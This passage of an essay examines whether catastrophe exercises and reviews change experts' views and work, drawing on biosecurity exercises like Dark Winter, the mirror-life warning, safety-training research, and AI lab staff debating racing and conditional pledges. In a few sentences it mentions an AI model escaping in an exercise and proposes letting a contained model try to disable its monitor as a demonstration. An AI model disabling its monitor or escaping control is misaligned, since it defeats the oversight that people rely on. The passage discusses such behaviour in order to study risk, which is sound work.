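Some of the change might also come from finding out what colleagues think. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. To test this, a lab could have one group of engineers do a short Delphi study and another do the exercise. If both groups' views changed by the same amount, the lab could skip writing a scenario.

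Exercises and incidents may also reinforce each other. An engineer who had played through a model's escape in an exercise might have seen the Hugging Face breach as the start of a scenario she recognised, while a colleague who hadn't saw an embarrassing security failure. A questionnaire at the end of the exercise would have missed that difference, so the lab would have to follow up with both of them after the next real incident.

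## What have biosecurity exercises changed?

Specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent dangerous outbreaks of disease, have used exercises to alarm people, mostly senior officials, for at least 25 years. Life scientists, who are more like AI lab staff, have more often had seminars and technical reviews. Some biologists gave up work towards one especially dangerous kind of organism after a review.

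### Dark Winter

In the late 1990s, a small group of American experts wanted the government to prepare for a smallpox attack. One of them, Donald Henderson, had led the campaign that eradicated the disease. He thought an attack was unlikely but potentially catastrophic. Security officials weren't used to treating disease as a weapon, and many doubted the threat. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff describes how the group designed the Dark Winter exercise to raise awareness among senior security experts and "catalyze actions" to improve prevention and response.

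Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, former CIA director James Woolsey played the CIA director, and Oklahoma's governor, Frank Keating, played himself. The organisers chose the players partly because serving officials would believe them afterwards. The exercise was also meant to reach people who weren't in the room, whereas one for lab engineers would usually be meant to change the players themselves.

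*Dark Winter* (2001), a script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, begins with a crisis in the Gulf. Then smallpox appears in Oklahoma City, and the country has 12 million doses of vaccine. The designers posed as government aides to brief the players, and gave them memos and television news clips.

Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, sets out what the players decided at three simulated meetings of the National Security Council:

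- On day 1, with 50 known or suspected cases, they chose to vaccinate patients' contacts and key workers, which would take about a million doses. They also told the public immediately and sent another aircraft carrier group to the Gulf.
- By day 6 there were 2,000 cases and 300 deaths. They let each state decide how to isolate people, got drug companies to start making vaccine, and accepted four million doses from Russia.
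- By day 13 there were 16,000 cases and no vaccine left. The exercise ended there, with the players expecting each new wave of infections to be ten times bigger than the last.

According to Lakoff, no decision could have averted disaster. The players failed to get the outbreak under control, and a congressional committee chairman who watched the video learned this when he asked his staff how the players had succeeded.

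The organisers concluded that hospitals and vaccine makers had no spare capacity, and that federal and state governments were badly coordinated. The players were alarmed. Keating called the lack of preparation "astonishing", and Nunn told Congress that it was "a real emergency", according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. But nobody seems to have measured the players' views beforehand, and public testimony after a dramatic exercise is weak evidence that their views changed.

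### Did the exercise cause the vaccine stockpile?

Supporters often credit Dark Winter with the American stockpile of smallpox vaccine. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week after Tara O'Toole and others briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001. O'Toole had helped design the exercise and was working at Pittsburgh when the article appeared, so its report is close to the organisers' own account. Barrett also says the briefings won support for a vaccination campaign, but his source is the website SourceWatch.

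The order of events makes it hard to give the exercise most of the credit.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The government orders 40 million doses from the British firm Acambis |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place |
| July 2001 | Nunn testifies to Congress |
| 11 September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington; Cheney later watches the Dark Winter video |
| 4 October 2001 | A man in Florida is diagnosed with anthrax; President Bush backs vaccine for everyone |
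| November 2001 | The government orders another 155 million doses |

The exercise's script mentions the 2000 contract. The players' testimony doesn't seem to have produced a large new order in the 11 weeks between the exercise and 11 September. HealthDay (2001) attributed the urgency of the November order to the hijackings and the anthrax letters. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) likewise traces the change in smallpox policy to "the events of 2001", but adds that little is known about how the most senior officials made their decisions.

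But the attacks alone don't explain why officials focused on smallpox. The terrorists used aeroplanes, and the letters contained anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines* (Usborne, 2001) reports that the Dark Winter video persuaded Cheney that every citizen needed a dose of smallpox vaccine. The exercise could have given frightened officials a specific danger to prepare for.

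Even that may overstate Dark Winter's effect. Government biodefence experts had already agreed in 1999 that smallpox was the main biological threat, and Henderson was advising the health secretary by October 2001. He could have made the same case without a video. Most likely, the attacks made the government willing to spend the money, and Dark Winter helped a few well-placed people argue for spending it on smallpox, perhaps sooner and on a larger scale than they would have otherwise.

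People who took Dark Winter seriously still disagreed about what to do with the vaccine. Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate widely before any attack because he doubted that health officials could do it fast enough during one. Henderson, who had helped bring Dark Winter to the White House, opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine occasionally kills people.

### The transmission rate

Dark Winter assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, and this assumption accounted for much of the outbreak's size. At that rate, the scenario's 3,000 infections lead to three million new cases in the third further round of transmission (3,000 × 10³). If each person infects three others instead, that round produces 81,000 new cases (3,000 × 3³), about 37 times fewer.

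J. Michael Lane, who had run smallpox eradication at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), thought the lower figure much more realistic. He told Scientific American, in *Uncertain Threat*, that patients rarely infected more than two or three people and were usually bedridden by the time they became infectious. He also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, a CDC modeling paper by Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), assumed that each patient infected three others.

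The organisers replied, reasonably, that European outbreaks before eradication suggested one patient could infect 10 to 20 others, and that Americans in 2001 had less immunity and travelled more. Later modelling reported by HealthDay gives them some support. In it, each early case led to up to 12 infections, falling to six once health authorities recognised the outbreak. But that fall matters a great deal. Lakoff also writes that the designers modelled their rate on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis, so they didn't choose it for being the most likely.

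Barrett's account of that outbreak includes much that the players weren't told. The man who brought the virus home from a pilgrimage apparently infected 11 people, but none of the 37 other passengers on his bus or the 21 people in his household. The disease mainly hit Kosovo, whose Albanian majority had poor health services. A player who knew this might have asked which American communities had few clinics, as well as how many doses were left.

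Some of the exercise's lessons don't depend on the rate. The players argued over whether the president or the governors should control the National Guard, and the government needed an answer at any plausible rate. But the rate matters for deciding how much vaccine to buy or how worried to be. The speed of AI progress raises the same problem in an AI exercise. A lab can learn from a very fast scenario that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a training run, but it shouldn't use the scenario to predict how fast AI will progress.

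The scenario also cast suspicion on Iraq, which had nothing to do with the real attacks that autumn. According to Scientific American, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to Dark Winter several times. This doesn't prove that the exercise affected the decision to invade Iraq, but participants can come away suspicious of a scenario's villain as well as learning its lessons. An engineer might likewise become suspicious of China after playing a game in which China always steals the model.

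### Clade X and Event 201

*Clade X*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes a day-long exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten players again acted as the president's advisers, this time in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. They had to consider travel restrictions and decide who should get scarce medical care and vaccine. By the end, about 150 million people had died in the simulation.

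The players already knew the subject well. O'Toole, who had helped design Dark Winter, played the homeland security secretary. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in 2001, and former CDC director Julie Gerberding played the CDC director. They were well placed to give advice but unlikely to change their minds about whether pandemics are dangerous.

After Clade X, the organisers made six recommendations, including the ability to produce new vaccines and drugs quickly, a stronger public health system, and an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018). Days before the exercise, the White House had lost its senior official for global health security, and it folded his team into other offices. In 2019, however, Congress renewed the main law on pandemic preparedness. Susan Brooks, a congresswoman who had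 played in Clade X, was one of the sponsors, but the law was due for renewal anyway.

Brooks also took part in a later rerun, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, held for two senior administration officials and members of its own commission, including three members of Congress. The rerun at least presented the problem to people who could vote on it.

Event 201, a pandemic exercise, took place in New York on 18 October 2019, with 15 players from business, government and public health. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. The players discussed how to distribute medical supplies, keep trade and travel going, and deal with false information. The Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation then jointly called for more cooperation between governments and companies, including on vaccine stocks.

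Tom Inglesby, the center's director, said the exercise "really does shake up assumptions", according to LittleSis' *Event 201*. COVID-19 appeared within about two months, which left almost no time to act on the advice and made the exercise's effect impossible to separate from the pandemic's. Conspiracy theorists later treated the exercise's resemblance to the pandemic as proof that the organisers had planned the outbreak. A lab that rehearses an AI escape shortly before a real one could face similar accusations.

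### Preparedness in a real emergency

Hospitals and health agencies hold many more exercises that are less well known. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on them. Exercises generally left participants feeling more knowledgeable and better prepared, and helped organisations find gaps in their plans. But most of the evidence came from questionnaires and discussions soon after an exercise, and very little came from real emergencies.

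Skryabina later worked on one of the exceptions, a study of health staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. Staff who had taken part in an exercise beforehand reported feeling better prepared than those who hadn't. Their reports are more useful than a questionnaire at the end of a training day because they had since treated real casualties. But their patients may not have done any better, and keener staff may have been more likely to attend the exercise.

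Exercises can also reveal problems that nobody fixes. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans couldn't cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, the government had not acted on many of the lessons. The people in the exercise had reached the right conclusion, so changing their beliefs further would hardly have helped.

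### Seminars for life scientists

From 2004, Brian Rappert, a social scientist, and Malcolm Dando, a biologist who works on arms control, ran about 25 seminars for researchers at British universities. The seminars covered dual-use research, meaning work with a legitimate purpose that someone could also use to cause harm. Roughly 600 people took part. Rappert, Dando and their colleagues later took the format to other countries and reached a few thousand people.

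The sessions were usually part of a department's ordinary seminar series, so the audience wasn't limited to people who were already worried. The speakers presented real cases, such as an Australian experiment that accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier. They then asked whether the researchers should have done the experiment, whether they should have published it, and who, if anyone, should have reviewed it first. Participants argued with each other about the answers, so the sessions were closer to a tabletop exercise than to a lecture, although nobody played a role.

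Rappert and Dando reported in 2005 seeing little sign that participants considered biological weapons a serious threat, or thought life science research made it worse. Few knew much about the treaty that bans such weapons. Many defended publishing. Some argued that if one group didn't do an experiment, another would, the same argument AI researchers make about rival labs.

These discussions are good evidence of the views scientists bring to a seminar, but much weaker evidence that a seminar changes anyone, since the organisers didn't give participants matched questionnaires before and after. They also didn't follow participants' later work, so they would have missed any scientist who redesigned or dropped an experiment. The clearest effect was on policy. Rappert and Dando used what they had heard to argue that universities should teach biosecurity, and in 2008 the treaty's member states discussed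 education for scientists at length.

Around 600 engineers at AI labs would probably know more about AI risk than those biologists knew about biological weapons, but the format would still suit a lab. At an ordinary team's weekly meeting, a facilitator could present the Hugging Face breach, ask who should have been able to stop the test, and let the engineers disagree. The exercise would take an hour, and no one would have to play the role of a superintelligence.

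### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had hoped to, partly to learn how life works. One of them was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who received a grant with colleagues in 2019 to work towards a mirror cell.

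As the idea became more realistic, a group of scientists assessed what a mirror bacterium might do if it escaped. The group brought together people who wanted to build synthetic cells and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect a mirror bacterium.
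2. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and other natural predators would probably struggle to control it.
3. It could still grow, because some nutrients are the same in both forms.
4. It might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala, published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They now recommended that nobody create the bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts to do so. Adamala stopped her own work towards a mirror cell, and other signatories abandoned that goal.

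This was an expert risk assessment, not a role-play, so it can't show that acting out a catastrophe changes what scientists work on. It does show that some scientists will change their work because of a danger nobody has seen, even when work they had hoped to do would help make it possible. These scientists seem to have changed their minds because specialists in other fields answered questions they couldn't. A biologist who builds cells may not know how much the immune system depends on molecular shape, but an immunologist can give her an answer that she can check.

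The assessment didn't convince everyone. Some researchers who make mirror-image molecules worry that broad restrictions would hinder useful work, since these molecules might make longer-lasting drugs. The group tried to avoid this by opposing mirror organisms while supporting most work on the molecules. This also made it easier for scientists to give up the most dangerous goal, because they could do so without giving up their careers.

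### What carries over to AI labs

The scientists who stopped pursuing mirror life gave up a research goal that was probably at least a decade away, had no customers, and supported no company. An AI engineer who refuses to work on a more capable model may lose her job, and her employer may fall behind a rival that continues. Her lab could reduce these risks by naming a narrow piece of work to stop, as the mirror-life group did. She may find it much easier to refuse to give a model control of its own monitoring than to refuse to work on AI.

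Secrecy is another obstacle. The biologists could bring in outside specialists and publish 300 pages for critics to examine. Lab staff's best evidence may come from an unreleased model that they can't discuss outside the company. An internal review could still include security and alignment staff from other teams, but they would all work for the same company, and outsiders would have to take their conclusions on trust.

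The hazards also differ in how far people can demonstrate them. Critics of Dark Winter could check its transmission rate against dozens of real outbreaks, and the mirror-life group could reason from known facts about immunity without making the organism. AI researchers have no past takeovers to study, and the science of how a much more capable system would behave is less settled. But they can safely demonstrate parts of the danger, for instance by giving a contained model a chance to disable its monitor. An engineer who sees her own lab's model do so learns something she could not have learned from any scripted scenario, including RAND's AI-enabled pandemic.

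A lab that wants its researchers to reconsider a project could therefore combine the two approaches. It might use a short exercise to get a team asking how its plan to automate AI research could fail, then give the team a few months with security and alignment specialists to find out which of those failures could actually happen. The team would need to know in advance that the lab was prepared to drop the plan.

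## Do exercises change how staff work and which projects they choose?

No study seems to have followed AI lab staff after a catastrophe exercise to see whether they worked differently or picked other projects. Researchers know much more about workplace safety training, which often changes what people do, at least when it gives them something specific to do. Project choice is harder to predict. Some biologists gave up on mirror life because of the danger, but many people at AI labs think their work could end in catastrophe and continue it, some of them because of that belief.

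### What safety training changes

Burke, Sarpy and colleagues (2006), in *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods*, pooled 95 studies covering 20,991 people. They grouped the training by how actively learners had to take part. Lectures, pamphlets and videos were the least engaging, and feedback and step-by-step instruction programmes were in the middle. The most engaging courses used hands-on practice or behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task correctly and then do it themselves.

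The more engaging the training was, the more workers learned and the more their accidents, illnesses and injuries fell. All three kinds of training improved behaviour at work. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* reports that Burke and colleagues thought the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging, but it describes their results on safety performance as mixed. The advantage of hands-on training was therefore clear for workers' knowledge but less clear for their behaviour.

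These were quasi-experimental studies, which usually compare groups without random assignment. A company that pays for hands-on practice may also have better equipment and stricter supervisors, which could prevent accidents on their own.

In 2011 Burke and a different group of colleagues published a second meta-analysis, *The dread factor*, which tested whether the effect of training depends on how severe the hazard is. It covered 113 studies and 24,694 workers in 16 countries. Engaging training improved both knowledge and behaviour considerably more than less engaging training when the hazards were severe, such as explosions or toxic chemicals, but the two did about equally well when the hazards were milder. Burke's explanation was that practice and discussion make trainees realise how frightening a danger is, which makes them keener to learn how to avoid it.

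This may not apply to AI exercises, even though few hazards are more severe than a catastrophe. Good training lets a worker who handles toxic chemicals practise fitting the respirator that will protect her, whereas an engineer who spends an afternoon playing the US president doesn't practise anything she will do in her job. The exercise would be much more like Burke's most engaging courses if she played herself, noticed a warning during a simulated training run and stopped the run.

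The comparison between severe and mild hazards is also made across different studies, so some other feature of the dangerous workplaces might explain the difference. Randomised trials don't settle the question. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) searched for such trials for *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*. Safety+Health's *How effective is OHS training on worker behavior, health?* reports that the review covered 22 studies, in which training improved workers' behaviour but had inconsistent effects on their health. There were too few studies to say whether a single highly engaging session works better than a single less engaging one, which is the comparison a lab faces when choosing between an afternoon of role-play and a good lecture.

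Behaviour can also improve without much change in attitude. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* describes a study by Loosemore and Malouf, who found that construction workers' average attitude score rose by just 3.78% with mandatory safety training. A builder may clip on his harness because he has learned how, or because the foreman is watching, even if he cares no more about safety than before. Similarly, a lab that wants engineers to run a particular check might do better to teach them how to run it than to persuade them that AI could end the world.

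### What management rewards

New habits last only if people can keep them up when doing so is inconvenient. Organisational psychologists use the term safety climate for workers' shared beliefs about what management really rewards. Dov Zohar, who introduced the idea in 1980, later argued that workers form these beliefs largely by watching what happens when safety conflicts with speed. If a lab promotes the engineer who shipped on time and overlooks the one who found the fault, their colleagues will conclude that speed matters more to management, even if the chief executive has said that safety comes first.

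A team might leave an exercise determined to investigate every odd test result for as long as it takes. The first time, their manager agrees. The second time, the release is late, and she asks why they are slower than the team next door. By the third odd result, they have learned to investigate quickly, even if none of them has changed their mind about AI.

Zohar tested the idea at an equipment maintenance centre by giving supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The workers used earplugs more often and had fewer minor injuries, although they received no training themselves. If labs work similarly, an exercise could improve engineers' behaviour more by changing what their managers ask about each week than by frightening the engineers.

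Safety climate is probably not the only thing that affects whether training carries over to the job. Stephenson, who ran training research at NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety, called for more research on this in *The Effectiveness of Workplace Training*.

### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

The workshops that Google has run for its engineers are much closer to a futures exercise than a safety course is. Each is for a single team and lasts one or two days. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, describe four steps:

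1. The team discusses the values behind its work and where its plans fall short of them.
2. Facilitators present a story, written for that team, which projects its technology five or ten years ahead and ends on a cliffhanger. Participants take roles and argue against each other.
3. They practise reasoning about values that conflict.
4. They write "responsibility objectives" to go into the team's ordinary goals and product plans.

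*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that facilitators ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. In the example closest to a technical decision, a product team was changing its software's architecture. The engineers found the planned exercises irrelevant, so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked what was worrying them. The team turned out to have been avoiding a conflict between scaling up the system and keeping it fair. By the end of the session, it had committed to revised objectives for the next development cycle. It is unclear whether the team then built anything differently.

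The facilitators followed up with teams where they could, but not systematically. Objectives written into planning documents tended to come up again in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterwards. One team had to shelve its written objectives when a restructuring changed its project, though a presentation and an internal website from the workshop kept discussion going in neighbouring teams.

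An AI lab could easily copy the last step. After a simulated loss of control, a team might write, "Before the research agent starts its own training runs, show that the engineer on call can stop one within five minutes." Checking a month later whether the team had done it would measure behaviour much better than asking engineers whether they feel more responsible.

It is hard to say how much the workshops achieve. In 2023 Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying the method's effectiveness separately, but three years later they had still not formally evaluated outcomes. They acknowledge that teams volunteered and that the facilitators, who worked for Google, had a stake in the programme looking good. The workshops invite teams to ask whether they should pursue a project at all, but no team drops one in the published examples.

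The failures that Lange and colleagues collected may be more useful to a lab than the successes. Some senior engineers thought role-play was silly, though the others usually joined in once one person embraced a role. In another session, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the team's own system, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge corrected it. Participants also passed responsibility to others, with remarks like "that's a policy decision". This would be even easier after a catastrophe exercise, because many of the decisions in it do belong to presidents and chief executives.

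Timing was another problem. Teams sometimes postponed the workshop when they were close to a launch, though they may have needed it most then. The further in the future a scenario was set, the less relevant it seemed to participants' daily decisions. Someone writing a story about superintelligence for engineers who are trying to finish a release will face both difficulties.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

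Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, tried a slower method. He joined an engineering laboratory that worked on nanotechnology and talked to researchers while they were making decisions. He asked what they were deciding, what they were considering, what else they could do and what might follow. He wanted only to make them aware that they could choose differently, but one researcher changed several decisions, and the conversations didn't seem to delay the work.

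Fisher then led Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project that ran 30 such studies in laboratories across 13 countries. Each study was meant to place a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory for 12 weeks. According to the abstract of *Socio-technical Integration Research*, the conversations take place during routine work, so they can influence a decision while it is still open. In an annual report published by CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, the project described some of its own early results as "strongly suggestive" that this was possible and useful.

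*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* uses STIR's vocabulary, which helps distinguish a change in thinking from a change in behaviour. At first, assumptions influence the research unnoticed. Then a researcher becomes aware of them, and finally she may deliberately do something differently.

An engineer's team might test each model for dangerous abilities only after training has finished. When a visitor asks why, the engineer says they have always done it that way, then realises that the reason was to save computing time on much weaker models. She is now more aware, but that alone doesn't make the next model safer. Her behaviour changes if she adds a test halfway through training. An evaluator who asked only whether the conversation was thought-provoking would give it the same score whether or not she added the test.

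STIR involves twelve weeks of questions about real decisions, which is very different from a four-hour exercise with pretend ones, so it doesn't show that exercises work. It does suggest that a lab might get more from someone who comes back when the next decision is due. Lange and colleagues cite some evidence that shorter visits can also work. But Viseu, writing in *Caring for nanotechnology?* (2015) about being a social scientist in a technical facility, thought the results of such arrangements needed more attention.

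Plemmons, Esterling and their collaborators tested structured conversations among colleagues more rigorously, in a randomised trial in science and engineering laboratories at two American universities. Laboratories in the programme discussed how they shared authorship and managed data, using their own projects. More than four months later, their members reported better discussions of research ethics than members of the other laboratories. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, have since partly replicated and extended the work on data management. However, the trial measured what people said about their laboratory, and better discussions about data don't necessarily lead to better data management.

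### Worried and still building

So far the evidence has been about people doing the same job more carefully. Some organisers of AI exercises also hope that people who see the danger will slow down or stop. This assumes that people who perceive more risk will show more restraint, and the AI labs are already a rough test of that assumption.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models there and at OpenAI. As reported earlier, he thought Anthropic's staff had taken in the stakes and OpenAI's hadn't. His account suggests that fear doesn't reliably lead to restraint. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said Anthropic's staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be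 as responsible.

Two people still at Anthropic largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that the more senior people were, the more they worried. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

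Three employees' posts can't show what a whole company thinks. Anthropic might also be moving more slowly than it would with a less worried staff, but nobody can observe that comparison. And worry may not have caused the racing, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety and probably attracts people who were already worried. But if Coxon is right, an exercise that made OpenAI's engineers as concerned as Anthropic's could produce a second company whose staff worry but race anyway, much as players in AI games have done.

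The petition described earlier, *Pacing the Frontier*, fits this pattern. On 28 July, the day of publication, 533 of its signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

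The comments under the petition show that people who sign the same statement can behave in many different ways. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the training of the base models behind Claude, wrote that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous and that the ability to slow down seemed prudent. Swante Scholz, at Google, worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, at Anthropic, didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Coxon also signed and left about six weeks later.

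Other worried people move into safety work, or start there. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote under the petition that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because the technology could go very well or very badly. Organisers of exercises would probably most like to see this response, but it isn't the same as holding back AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, although he also favours slowing down. A safety researcher who accepts the argument about needing more powerful AI has a reason to want the next model sooner, so an exercise could lead staff to join a lab's safety team without delaying the lab's models.

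### One engineer and three beliefs about rivals

Fear can lead an engineer to favor racing or restraint, depending largely on what she expects other companies to do. The engineer from the first section, whose employer has offered her a job automating AI research, wants to know whether her lab should race or slow down, because she would rather not help it make the wrong choice.

Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if a careless rival builds superhuman AI first, 20% if her own lab builds it first in a rush, 10% if her lab builds it first while taking its time, and 5% if every lab slows down. If rivals are racing, her lab has a 60% chance of being first if it races too, and 20% if it slows down alone. These numbers are invented to illustrate how she would reason.

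| What she expects rivals to do | Risk if her lab races | Risk if her lab slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Race whatever her lab does | 24% | 26% |
| Copy her lab | 24% | 5% |
| Slow down whatever her lab does | 20% | 5% |

In the top row, racing gives a risk of 24% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%), and slowing down alone gives 26% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%). On these numbers, she couldn't make the world safer by getting only her own lab to slow down. She could take the job in good conscience, or join the safety team to make her lab's racing less dangerous.

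If she thinks rivals will copy her lab, her best option is to argue for a slowdown they can see. Taking the job would add to the race she wants her lab to end. If rivals are going to slow down anyway, perhaps because governments force them to, she has no safety reason to race. She would have to justify the job by its pay, or by the good AI might do if it arrives sooner.

Now suppose an exercise frightens her so much that she doubles all these risk estimates. In the top row, the risk is now 48% with racing and 52% with slowing down. Racing still looks better, now by four points instead of two, so the added fear has given her a slightly stronger reason to race.

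She would choose to slow down instead if the exercise convinced her that her own lab in a rush would be as dangerous as a careless rival. Racing would then carry a 30% risk, while slowing down would still carry 26%. She would switch once she put the risk from her own lab's rush above about 23%. A scenario in which the careful company's tests fail could therefore encourage restraint, while one in which the villain is always a foreign rival could encourage racing, even if both were equally frightening.

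She also doesn't need to be sure that rivals would follow. If they will either slow down too or race regardless, slowing down is the better choice once she sees about a 10% chance that they will follow. But if she put the danger from a careless rival at 60%, twice her earlier estimate, she would need to see about a 31% chance. So a lab that wanted to know how an exercise had affected its engineers would have to ask what they now thought of their competitors, as well as how worried they were.

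### Who would do the work instead?

The table equates the lab's choice with hers, but she is only one engineer, and if she turns down the job, the lab will probably give it to someone else. If the job lasts two years and the lab takes a month to find a replacement who is 95% as productive, the project loses about two months of her work, or 9% of what she would have contributed (1 month plus 5% of the other 23). The replacement also leaves a gap wherever he worked before, and if that was the safety team, her refusal may have made things worse.

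The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, badly needs work, and a laboratory that researches them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams objected that utilitarians, who judge an act by its results, find it obvious that George should accept. He thought they were ignoring George's own connection to what he does. An exercise could likewise lead an engineer to refuse to automate AI research because she doesn't want to be the person who did it, but her refusal wouldn't be a reason to expect the research to stop.

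Some researchers are much harder to replace than George. Companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). They probably wouldn't offer that much if the next candidate were nearly as good. The article, which draws on Axios reporting, says these researchers have unusual influence over company policy. Its example, from a passage about political strategy, is the decision by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to abandon plans for a further $25 million. A researcher with that much influence might achieve more by threatening to leave than by leaving.

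For everyone else, the replacement may soon be an AI model. Joseph wrote under the petition that models were doing more of the training work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, said that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran the experiments. If that continues, refusing will slow a lab less each year, so engineers who mean to use their leverage have a reason to do it early.

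Companies can replace each other too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. The employees changed their company's choice of project, which no exercise has been shown to do, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir.

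### Promising to stop if others do

A conditional pledge is meant to make it harder for a lab to replace staff who refuse a piece of work. Each person promises to refuse, but only once enough others have promised the same. A lab can cover for one missing engineer on a team of 40 but would struggle to cover for 30. If the pledge takes effect only when 30 have signed, nobody has to risk their job by going first.

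Signing *Pacing the Frontier* commits nobody to refusing anything, but several of the comments follow the same logic as a pledge. "We can't do this unless everyone does", wrote Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Jeff Klingner, at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people in China, the US and the various labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down. In his view, then, the petition could help just by making its signatories visible to each other. Without that visibility, thirty engineers who would each stop if the others did might carry on for years because none of them knows the others are willing.

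AI lab staff have already used one conditional threat successfully. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within days. The signatories were in an unusually strong position, however, because Microsoft had jobs waiting for them, anybody could see whether the board had met the demand, and many of them stood to lose money if the company fell apart. People who pledged to slow down AI would put the value of their own shares at risk, and no rival lab would offer to hire them for it.

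A pledge to slow down would also need a condition that people could check. "I will stop if other labs act responsibly" is too vague. An engineer might instead promise not to work on any training run directed mainly by AI systems unless outside inspectors could monitor it. The promise could take effect once 60% of the relevant staff at each of the three leading American labs had signed, and a trusted outsider could hold the names until then. Secrecy would matter to many people, since 267 of the petition's signatories were anonymous when it was published.

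The 60% threshold would be hard to get right, because with a lower one the lab could replace the people who stopped, and with a much higher one the pledge might never take effect. An engineer could then sign it for the credit, confident that she would never have to act on it, so her signature would be only a stated intention that carried little risk for her.

A slowdown that included only American labs would lose some people's support. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported the petition but wrote that the United States should avoid slowing down while its competitors advance. Alex Zhao, a colleague, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much bigger threat. Competition law, which Stephanie Chan listed among the obstacles, might also restrict agreements between companies to slow down.

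Safety commitments that depend on rivals being careful can also permit a lab to be less careful when rivals aren't. For example, OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There are limits on this, including a requirement that OpenAI disclose the adjustment publicly.

A futures exercise would be an inexpensive way to find out where a pledge to stop work might fail. Engineers could play the staff of three labs that had all signed the pledge, and the facilitator could secretly tell one team that it could win by continuing to work. The other teams would have to decide how to detect a violation and what to do if they only suspected one. Players might keep their word more readily than they would at work, because nobody in the game is giving up a salary.

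## Do exercises make staff readier to raise concerns or blow the whistle?

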